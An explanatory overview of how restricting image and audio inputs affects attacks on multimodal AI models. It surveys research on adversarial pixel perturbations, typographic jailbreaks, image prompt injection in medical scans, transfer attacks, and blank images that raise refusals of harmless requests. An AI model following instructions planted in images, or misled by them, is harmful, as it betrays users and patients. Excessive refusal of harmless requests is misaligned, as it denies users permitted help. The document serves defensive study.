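# Restricting image and audio inputs to make AI models harder to attack

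## What are image and audio inputs, and what does it mean to restrict them?

Many AI models now accept images and audio as well as text. Each type of input is a modality, and a model that accepts more than one is multimodal. Every added modality gives attackers another way to influence the model. They can put a forbidden request in an image, or plant instructions in a recording that someone else later gives to the model. Developers can respond by switching images or audio off, accepting them only from some sources or people, lowering their quality, or converting them to text before the model receives them. These restrictions either shrink the system's attack surface, which is all the inputs through which an attacker can influence it, or make that surface harder to exploit. How well they work depends a good deal on how images and audio are processed before they reach the language model.

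### From pixels to vectors

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Every later step is arithmetic on vectors. To give such a model an image, a developer has to turn the image into vectors of the same length.

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The system usually resizes the image first, so the model often receives different pixels from the ones the user uploaded. Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for the company's Claude models, describes a typical scheme. The system divides an image into patches of 28×28 pixels and counts each patch as one visual token, so an image of width w and height h uses ⌈w/28⌉ × ⌈h/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 1000×1000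 image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296. Newer models accept up to 4,784 visual tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. The system normally shrinks anything larger until it fits, so a 3840×2160 photograph reaches an older model at 1456×819. The token limit can apply even when neither side is too long. For example, a scanned A4 page of 1075×1520 pixels shrinks to 924×1307. OpenAI also resizes images, by rules that vary with the model and the chosen level of detail, and rejects any image that still exceeds 30,000 patches afterwards.

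The encoder, a neural network, then turns the patches into vectors. The AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) describes the three stages in Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The encoder first converts each patch of 16×16 pixels into a vector. A transformer, the same kind of network that language models use, then mixes information between patches, so that each patch's vector also reflects its surroundings. Finally, a small network called a merger combines each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which covers 32×32 pixels.

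The number of visual tokens per image differs between models. Google's Gemma 3 splits each 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Other systems cut a large image into tiles and encode each tile separately. For a tile of H×W pixels, patches P pixels wide and a merging factor D, *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) gives the number of tokens as N = HW/(D²P²), typically 256 per tile.

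Fine detail becomes harder to recover along the way, though in principle it need not, since a 32×32 region holds 3,072 numbers and the final token in Qwen3.8 has 2,048. When the AllSpark researchers tried to reconstruct such regions from the tokens with simple linear decoders, they recovered less than half of the variation in patterns that repeat more often than about every 42 pixels. Two finely striped patterns with light and dark swapped gave clearly different vectors after the first stage and almost the same vector after the last. Some small details do survive. In another test, the researchers lined up shapes 10 to 12 pixels wide, and a simple classifier could read the number of shapes from the visual tokens every time, even where the language model itself always got the count wrong. A defender therefore cannot assume that detail the model cannot report has no effect, because it may still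 be present in the vectors.

The vectors then go to the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen 2.5 VL places them in the model's context like the vector of any other token. The model then processes text and image as one sequence, and nothing in this step prevents words in a photograph from acting as an instruction. An attacker who computes tiny pixel changes also has much finer control than one who types text, because the vector for a patch shifts gradually as the pixels change, while a typed token has to come from the vocabulary.

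### From sound to vectors

A recording starts as a waveform, which is thousands of measurements of air pressure per second. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how a model that takes text, images, video and sound processes a recording. The system first converts it to 16,000 measurements per second, then computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands at each moment. Every 10 milliseconds, it adds a column computed from a window covering 25 milliseconds of sound. An audio encoder then compresses the spectrogram sixteenfold in time, from about 100 columns per second to roughly six vectors, which join the text and image vectors in the same sequence.

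*LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same method for a smaller model, which uses 12.5 vectors per second of audio. Google's Gemini uses 32 tokens per second, according to Google's *Audio understanding*. Gemini also reduces the data rate of audio files, mixes several channels into one, and can interpret non-speech sounds, such as birdsong or sirens.

Some designs work differently. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) removes the separate encoder and trains the language model to interpret the spectrogram after a simple projection. *LongCat-Next* (2026) converts sound into tokens from a fixed set, much as a tokenizer does with text. An attacker would have to target different components in these models, but the language model still receives a representation of the sound itself rather than a transcript.

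The alternative is to convert the input to text first. In a chained voice pipeline, one program transcribes speech, a language model responds to the transcript, and a third program reads the response aloud. Images can be converted by a captioning model or a program that extracts printed words. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that OpenAI moved its own voice product away from such chains because running the stages one after another added delay and the transcript dropped cues such as tone and pacing. OpenAI still recommends chaining to developers who want control over each stage. OpenAI's *Voice agents* notes that developers can then run policy checks on the transcript before the language model responds. A transcript keeps only the words of a recording, so a manipulation that depends on the exact waveform fails unless it changes the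 transcribed words, but a malicious instruction spoken plainly still comes through in the transcript.

### Safeguards that began with text

Developers rely on two main kinds of safeguard. Safety training comes after a model's main training and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Filters are separate programs, usually classifiers, that check the model's inputs or outputs and can block them.

Both started with text, largely because the language model came first. The Qwen Team built Qwen3-VL by connecting an image encoder to an existing language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trained only the merger between the two. Test questions and classifiers for harmful content also already existed as text, and reusing them took less work than starting over.

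OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for a model that takes in speech directly, shows how this reuse works. OpenAI ran its existing text classifier over transcripts of the audio going in and out. It also found that refusals trained on text carried over to speech. When a synthetic voice read out existing text safety tests, the share of answers that were not unsafe was 1.0, compared with 0.99 for text. That is a good result for ordinary spoken requests, but it is little evidence of how the model handles a manipulated recording, and OpenAI noted that such a test may not capture intonation, background noise and cross-talk. OpenAI's 2026 voice system still relies partly on text. Its model receives a continuous stream of sound, but Uberti and Malkani explain that parts of the safety infrastructure around it still work on separate messages, which the server derives from partial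 transcripts.

### Who is attacking

A restriction that stops one attacker can be useless against another, and the main distinction is whether the attacker is the user or someone else. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the model was trained to refuse, for example by photographing a written request instead of typing it. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model will process, such as an image on a web page, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the developer.

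If a developer accepts only images that the user uploads, an image planted on a web page can't reach the model unless the user saves and uploads it. This helps against injection but not against jailbreaks, because the user can still upload any image. Restricting image input to verified customers may deter abusive users from attempting jailbreaks, but it does little against injection, because an honest customer can still upload a document that contains an injection.

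Researchers have studied attacks that use images far more than attacks that use sound. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, of which 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio. Jailbreaks and other failures of safety training were the subject of 21 studies, and 14 concerned control over the model's behaviour, a group that includes prompt injection. Most of the rest concerned attempts to cause mistakes or corrupt training data. The survey classes 16 studies as white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. It classes 36 as black-box, meaning the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The remainder are in between or mixed.

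### The restrictions

Developers have four broad options:

- Switching a modality off. Anthropic makes image input available on every current Claude model, so a developer who wants a text-only customer service assistant has to reject images in their own software.
- Limiting a modality by source, user or task. On Amazon Bedrock, Claude accepts images inside a request but not as web links (source). OpenAI gave GPT‑4o's voice mode to a limited test group first (user), and trained the model not to identify people by their voices (task).
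- Input transformation, meaning a change to every image or sound before the model receives it. A developer might compress every upload as a JPEG file.
- Text conversion, which replaces the image or sound with a caption or transcript. The chained voice pipeline is the standard example.

These restrictions differ in how much they block. Switching a modality off stops any input from reaching its encoder, whereas a limit by task still lets inputs through and relies on the model to refuse, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent. Input transformation is a matter of degree, since the large providers already resize images and compress audio to reduce costs. It also affects honest users. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text in an image hard to read.

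### Measuring protection and cost

The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. Studies calculate this rate so differently that their figures often cannot be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined published jailbreak studies on text models and found several causes.

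The number of tries is one factor that affects an attack's reported success rate. A well-known comparison reported 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the second got only one response per request. With 392 tries, even a request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once.

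Another cause is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail against half of all attacks. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each can report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second. The test requests can also mislead. One widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model has no obvious reason to refuse. Comparing results with and without a restriction is therefore much safer within one study, using the same requests,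 number of tries and judge, than between studies.

Protection must also be weighed against false refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Some tests now use images to measure both. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), for example, uses pictures of written requests, some harmful and some harmless, such as how to make a cake.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, show that the refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading on its own. They sent 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests to open models, with and without a plain white image attached. Adding the image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests, but also from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones. To separate caution from judgement, Zhang and colleagues measure how well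 refusals distinguish the two groups, using d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the image, d′ falls from about 1.5 to 1.2, which means the model became somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as well as more cautious.

The same white image had the opposite effect on a version of the older model LLaVA-1.5, lowering its refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. Of 22 model settings, the image made 10 clearly stricter and 7 clearly looser. Removing image input would therefore make some of these models refuse more and others less, even when no attacker has put anything in the image.

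## How do images get past safeguards built for text?

A filter for typed text doesn't check the words in a photograph, and a model that learned to refuse typed requests may not refuse the same requests in a picture. Attackers can exploit this by computing tiny pixel changes that push the model towards a particular answer, by writing words inside an image, or by choosing a picture whose subject changes how the model treats a request. Computed changes depend on exact pixel values, while written words only have to be legible and a subject only has to be recognisable, so a restriction that stops one of these attacks can fail to stop the others.

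### Computed pixel changes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to change what the model does. Jain and colleagues give the general form of the computation. For an image x, a typed request t and an answer y that the attacker wants, the usual version is to find the change δ that solves

minimise −log p(y | x + δ, t), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i,

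where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The smaller −log p becomes, the more likely the answer. The limit ε keeps the altered image close to the original. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 means that no value may move by more than 16 steps. To make one image work with many requests, the attacker minimises the sum of this quantity over many requests and answers.

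An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how slightly increasing each colour value would change the quantity being minimised. The attacker adjusts every value a little in the direction that reduces this quantity, brings any that have passed the limit back to it, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. This works well on pixels because a small step has a small and fairly predictable effect, but an attacker working with text has to swap whole tokens and check whether each swap helped.

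*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial images with adversarial text on MiniGPT-4, an early open model that turns an image into 32 tokens. A 224×224 image has about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 have about 10¹²⁸. Searching for an adversarial text took roughly 12 times as much computation as searching for an image, and the resulting text still made the sentences the attack was trying to elicit less likely than the image did. Qi and colleagues caution that better methods for searching text could narrow this gap.

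The researchers computed their images only to make 66 hateful sentences more likely, yet the images weakened the model's refusals in general. MiniGPT-4 produced harmful answers to requests about violence and crime 50.1% of the time with an ordinary picture and 80.0% of the time with a perturbation of ε = 16/255. For disinformation, the rate rose from 48.9% with an ordinary picture to 91.1% with an image that had no limit on pixel changes. Since MiniGPT-4 already answered about half of these requests without any attack, the experiment is better evidence that such images can weaken refusals than of how much they would weaken them in a model with thorough safety training.

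The same computation can also produce images for prompt injection. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, computed images that made LLaVA, another open model, recommend a malicious download whatever the user asked, or copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker. At ε = 4/255, the download image worked 94% of the time, the email image 80% and a jailbreak image 76%. At 2/255, the rates fell to 0%, 0% and 8%, so the attacks needed a larger change than this to work reliably, though people would not easily notice a change of 4/255. The best computed text worked 13.5%, 0% and 82% of the time on the same three tasks. Images therefore had a large advantage for controlling exactly what the model wrote, but not for jailbreaks.

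An injected image may fill only part of what the model receives, as when an assistant works from screenshots of web pages. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, a patch covering 7% of the image triggered the download message 95% of the time if it always appeared in the same place. When its position varied, the patch had to cover 51% of the image to reach 98%.

### Words inside images

A typographic attack puts readable words inside an image, so it needs no access to the model and no computation. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) used this to jailbreak models by putting the forbidden request only in the picture and keeping the typed part of the message harmless. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models.

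Gong and colleagues blame the practice of adding an image encoder to a language model that already had safety training. The combined model learned to understand words in pictures, but it was not trained to refuse harmful requests written in them.

Some newer models do refuse requests written plainly in images. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent the same 313 harmful requests to five models using several published attacks. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, with one response per request.

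| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (request written plainly) | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| MML (request written in disguised form) | 81 | 2 | 90 | 96 | 78 |
| CS-DJ (parts of the request among other pictures) | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| VisCo (a picture that supplies a context) | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

GPT-4o resisted FigStep completely, but MML, which distorts the writing and has the model decode it, worked on 81% of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both attacks, but CS-DJ worked on it about a third of the time. Resistance to one typographic attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another. Neither commercial model is its developer's newest, so the results in the table may not hold for current products.

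A typographic attack fails if the model can't read the words. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, a Cisco study, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful prompts into images of text at twelve sizes. At 6 pixels, the attack worked 1.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15.0% on Mistral-Large-3. At 10 pixels, the rates were 21.6% and 73.5%, and larger text barely raised them. Some attackers hide words that appear only after the system shrinks the image.

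When the words come from someone other than the user, the attack is a prompt injection. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, took medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, and added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. In different trials, they put the instruction on the image itself, on a preceding image, or in the typed text. Across all these placements combined, the instruction raised the share of lesions missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

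Faint or tiny lettering, which a doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint lettering was less effective on the Claude models, and Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of lesions with it, fewer than it missed with no attack. This shows how noisy results from 18 patients can be. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second model check the first one's answer. The ethical instruction cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but neither measure protected the other three models.

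Accepting images only from a hospital's staff would not reliably stop this attack, because hospitals routinely receive scans from outside practices and someone could add the words before a scan arrives.

Text planted in an image doesn't have to be an instruction to mislead a model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added text falsely stating that there was bleeding to ten surgical video clips that showed none. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on these clips fell from 70% to 3%, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of four models, fell from 90% to 67%. A filter that looks for commands would miss such a statement, which also resembles the labels that medical equipment puts on a screen. Across eight kinds of task, misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 71% when it appeared at the start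 of a clip, and to 50% when it stayed on screen throughout.

In another test, on clips that did show bleeding, the researchers asked the models to describe the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. When a false "no bleeding" message was on screen, the models also got more of these descriptions wrong. The researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception, not just the final answer. That may be right, but a model could also accept the false message first and then write a description to match.

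### Pictures that change how a request is read

An attacker can also add pictures that contain no words, such as a scene that seems to give a harmful request some context. Chen and colleagues tried to measure what such pictures contribute. On GPT-4o, the harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time when typed alone, 0.0% with a harmless, unrelated picture, and 28.4% in the CS-DJ format, which writes parts of the request inside the image. Because of those written parts, this comparison can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the words.

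Chen and colleagues ran a more careful test that kept the words the same. They used a grid of twelve tiles, with the written request in three and pictures in the other nine. In one version, the pictures were scenes that an image generator had made to match the request. In the other, the researchers swapped scenes between requests, so the pictures were of the same kind and equally detailed but no longer matched. Swapping the scenes lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 11.9 percentage points, so whether the pictures fit the request can make a difference, at least for this model.

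The reason is less clear. The matching scenes may have made the model more willing to comply, or the mismatched ones, which came from other harmful requests, may have made it more cautious. Testing harmless generated scenes could distinguish between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues have not done this. They also found no significant effect on the other four models. Measured attack success rates varied by about 10 points depending on the automated judge, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain even for Qwen3-VL-8B.

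CS-DJ was based on a different theory, that a complicated image distracts the model from safety. But when Chen and colleagues varied the number of distinct pictures around the written request from one to three to nine, the success rate on Gemma 3 4B stayed at about 46%. On the same model, a seemingly minor difference in the tiles' white padding and borders went with a success rate of 60% rather than 41%. Nobody has explained that gap, which is larger than the effect of matching scenes. The gap also makes filtering difficult, and a simple check of each tile's visual density could not reliably separate attack tiles from ordinary photographs.

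### Why adding an image can weaken refusals

Gong and colleagues argue that safety training works mainly on text. If so, even an image with nothing harmful in it might weaken a model's refusals. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper. They gave three open models built around the language model Vicuna 1,110 harmful requests, along with ordinary photographs that the models did not need in order to answer.

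LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of the requests when the photograph was present and to 1.9% when Liu and colleagues removed it. The rate was still 56.9% when they replaced the photograph with a blank image, but fell to 5.5% when they replaced it with a written caption. Results for the other two models were similar. The presence of an image therefore mattered much more than what it showed.

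Liu and colleagues propose that an image moves a model's hidden states, the vectors each layer produces as it processes an input, away from the region where the model's text safety training works. When they plotted the hidden states from the end of each request, inputs with an image formed separate clusters from text-only inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model presumably has to represent an image somehow, and the separation could have nothing to do with refusals.

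The better evidence comes from reversing the shift. Let h be the hidden state for a request with its photograph, h_text the state for the request alone, and h_blank the state for the request with a meaningless image. The difference h_text − h_blank then approximates the direction back towards text, and the corrected state is

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank),

where α sets the strength of the correction. With a separate correction for each request, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, without any retraining. Its scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points each. This is good evidence that the shift contributes to the failure, although those tests do not show whether the correction also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

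The explanation probably doesn't apply to all models equally. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that a white image made a version of LLaVA-1.5 refuse fewer harmful requests but made Qwen3-VL-2B refuse more. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a harmless picture gave attackers no advantage on GPT-4o. An image may well shift the internal state of all these models, but the shift doesn't always reduce refusals. Safety training that includes images can also help. Liu and colleagues report that such training cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on the same requests to 2.0% or less. Developers can therefore use this training instead of removing images, at least against attacks that resemble the training examples.

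### Do computed images work on other models?

Computing a perturbation normally requires the model's weights, which most commercial developers keep private. But an attacker can compute an image using an open model's weights and send it to a closed model. If the attack transfers, meaning the image also works on the closed model, keeping the weights private gives much less protection.

Early results were mixed on whether images computed to attack one model also work on others. Images that Qi and colleagues computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic responses from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model. On a version of LLaVA with a different language model, they raised it only from 9.2% to 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for images computed on LLaVA itself. Bailey and colleagues computed one image on two models at once. It worked 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those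 two, and never on a third.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, then ran a much larger test with more than 40 open models. Their images always jailbroke the model they were computed on but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

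Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, two models started from identical components and one received some additional training data. An image computed on the first raised the second's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original. Continued training on the same data gradually removed the effect. But an image computed on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to most of the remaining similar models. A company that releases an open model and sells a closely related version may therefore be more exposed than one that keeps all its models private, although Schaeffer and colleagues did not test commercial models.

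These findings conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Qi and colleagues had shown an increase in toxic text on other models, which is easier to achieve than a full jailbreak. They also say only that they failed to find transferable attacks despite serious effort, not that such attacks are impossible. Bailey and colleagues noted that other researchers had transferred images that changed what a model appeared to recognise. A plausible reason such images transfer more easily than jailbreaks is that different encoders learn similar links between pictures and words, while the exact vectors that switch off one model's refusals need not affect another's.

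More recent work at Cisco uses such shared links. In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) began with images of written harmful requests that were too small, blurred or rotated to work as attacks. They used four open embedding models, which turn images and text into vectors and place matching ones near each other. With these models, they computed pixel changes that moved each image's vector closer to the vector of the text written in it. They then sent the altered images to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models. They had not used the commercial models to compute the changes.

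The idea came from the study of text sizes, where attacks succeeded more often when an image's vector was closer to the vector of the text it showed. The correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, but they may largely reflect how legible the text was. As the text grew from 10 to 28 pixels, the distance measured with one embedding model kept shrinking, but the success rate hardly changed.

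The attack partly transferred to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. On 50 selected requests, its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 28% for heavily blurred text and to 22% for rotated text. On GPT-4o, it rose from 0% to 10% for heavily blurred text and to 16% for rotated text. For the smallest text, the success rate reached only 2% on both models.

With the smallest text, GPT-4o at first failed to read 35 of the 50 images and refused 10. After the pixel changes, it failed to read 10 and refused 28, so the changes had mostly made the requests readable enough to refuse. With rotated text, however, Claude's refusals fell from 27 to 19. Balakrishnan and Mendapara conclude that the pixel changes can weaken refusals as well as restore readability. The changes can also make an attack less successful, as on Mistral-Large-3, where the success rate fell from 86% to 74% for text with several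 kinds of distortion.

The way the requests were chosen limits what can be concluded from these rates. Balakrishnan and Mendapara chose requests that had failed as distorted images on both GPT-4o and Claude, so the starting success rate was necessarily 0%, and a second try might have produced a few successes without any perturbation. A comparison with random pixel changes of the same size would show how much of the rise came from computing the perturbation. The requests had also already worked on both models as typed text, so a user looking for a jailbreak would gain little from converting them into images unless a filter was blocking the typed version.

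Cisco sees the main danger in images that get past filters. Its blog series about the two studies, *Reading Between the Pixels*, describes images that a model can read but people and text-extraction software cannot. Such images would defeat a filter that extracts the printed words and checks them before the model receives the image. However, Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not test their images against any such filter, and each image took about two and a half hours to compute.

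## Why would fewer input types leave less to attack and less to test?

None of the image attacks described so far can reach a model that accepts only text. Removing an input type also blocks undiscovered attacks that use it, and gives testers fewer kinds of input to cover. How much this helps is harder to judge, because the number of possible inputs doesn't reliably indicate how many are dangerous.

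### Counting the possible inputs

One way to compare input types is to count the bits needed to specify one input. With b bits, there are 2ᵇ possible inputs. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Images and sound take far more bits than text of ordinary length.

| Input | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of text | 1,000 × 16.6 | about 16,600 |
| 512×512 colour image | 512 × 512 × 3 colours × 8 bits | about 6.3 million |
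| The same image at 128×128 | 128 × 128 × 3 colours × 8 bits | about 393,000 |
| Ten seconds of 16-bit sound at 16 kHz | 10 × 16,000 × 16 bits | about 2.6 million |

The larger image has about 380 times as many bits as the text. Shrinking it to 128×128 removes fifteen sixteenths of those bits but still leaves about 24 times as many as the text has.

These figures overstate what the language model can use. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can extract from one input vector. The researchers kept the model fixed and adjusted a single vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. For Llama-3.2-1B, a vector has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, but it supplied only about 2,265 bits of information about a random text.

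Qwen3.8 turns a 512×512 image into 256 visual tokens. At 2,265 bits each, they would carry about 580,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of what the pixels hold but 35 times as much as 1,000 text tokens. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two different models, and an image encoder probably can't produce every vector that Kuratov and colleagues could.

A smaller image doesn't always produce fewer visual tokens, either. InternVL3.5 cuts an image into at most 12 tiles and turns each into 256 tokens, and according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), it chooses the number of tiles mainly by the image's shape. A small image can therefore fill about as much of the model's context as a large one. The attacker still has fewer pixel values to choose with a small image, because the tiles are made by enlarging it.

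### Why the count is not the risk

Some attacks need very few bits. A written instruction of 20 tokens takes about 330 bits, so reducing an image from 6.3 million bits to 393,000 does not stop it if the model can still read the text.

Most possible images are harmless. Nearly all of them look like television static, and an attacker who picked images at random would almost never find one that made a model misbehave. But attackers can compute their images instead, and there can be a harmful image close to whatever image they start from, even if harmful images are extremely rare overall.

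In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied a version of this problem in CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the score reached 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a simple description. The resulting images still looked like noise to people. These images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs of one kind of scene varied in only about 20.

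The random starting points probably explain much of that variety. But the search could still find a match from very different starting points, and it worked just as well for a meaningless string of letters. In a related test of 18 image classifiers, the matches for those that resisted attacks better varied less and lay further from random starting points. These results concern what a model recognises in an image, and a language model's refusals may behave differently. Most image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models, which suggests that refusals are at least more specific to each model.

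### How much output can an attacker control?

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate for each bit of input. Fort added computed changes to the vectors of the first few tokens and tried to make the model produce a random sequence of tokens exactly. If the attacker controls the vectors of a tokens, the longest sequence that works half the time is

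t = κa,

where κ depends on the model. Controlling only half of the numbers in each vector halves the length. For vectors of d numbers with p bits each, and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of input bits needed per output bit is

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V).

For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with d = 2,048, p = 16 and V = 50,304, Fort measured κ ≈ 128, which gives χ ≈ 16. χ ranged from 15 to 25 across the five Pythia models and reached 49 among the other models. Kuratov and colleagues' later measurements on random text imply a χ of about 14 for Llama-3.2-1B and 30 for Pythia-1.4B. The two studies used different methods, so their agreement within a factor of two supports Fort's estimate fairly well.

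Fort also tried replacing the tokens themselves in the smallest Pythia model. Dictating one output token took about eight input tokens, or roughly 8 input bits per output bit, compared with 22 when changing vectors. Text therefore gives an attacker more control per bit, but vectors have far more bits. In this model a token has about 16 bits and its vector has 8,192, so one altered vector could dictate 24 output tokens. Fort concludes that splitting text into tokens is itself a strong defence, and that images bypass it because they enter the model as vectors.

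If 20 bits of pixels could control one bit of output, a 128×128 image could control nearly 1,200 tokens, more than enough for a harmful answer or a malicious command. The real figure is probably lower, because encoders discard information and an attacker who can change each colour value by at most 16 steps has about 5 bits per value instead of 8. Fort put no limit on the size of the changes, did not test images, and used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Still, shrinking images to 128×128 probably wouldn't, by itself, leave an attacker with too few bits, because the margin is large.

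### Does a larger image need a smaller change?

Input size may also affect how small a change can be and still work. Suppose that a unit in a neural network adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Training usually starts from random weights with a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the sum at about the same scale however many inputs there are. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum changes it by about

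d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the sum by only about ε, so the attacker's advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that the same rule holds for many common image classifiers at the start of training. Under this rule, shrinking an image from 512×512 to 128×128 would make a given change to each pixel about a quarter as effective. They then enlarged 32×32 pictures to sizes up to 256×256 by copying pixels, trained a network on each size, and found that the rule still held after ordinary training.

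Adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked images, weakened this effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried adversarial training on photographs that had real detail at 256×256, and the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than smaller copies did. A developer who can retrain the model may therefore get better results from adversarial training at full resolution than from reducing the resolution.

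Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispute that image size is the underlying cause. They also enlarged pictures, of handwritten digits, by copying pixels, and found that ordinary classifiers became easier to fool. But they proved that the best possible classifier would not become easier to fool. It could average each block of copied pixels to recover the original picture and classify that, so an attacker would need to change each pixel by as much as before. They think the complexity of the pictures matters more. Small colour photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values.

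These two results are compatible because one describes the networks that ordinary training produces, while the other describes the best that any network could do. The result about ordinary training is more relevant to someone deploying an existing model.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank detailed images to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400 and trained 192 classifiers, some with defences. For each size, they took the most robust classifier and measured the distortion (the mean squared change per pixel value) needed to fool it on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, this distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another. The square-root rule predicts a factor of 39, because squared changes should shrink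 in proportion to the number of pixels. The distortion fell as predicted but by less, perhaps because most of these most robust classifiers had adversarial training.

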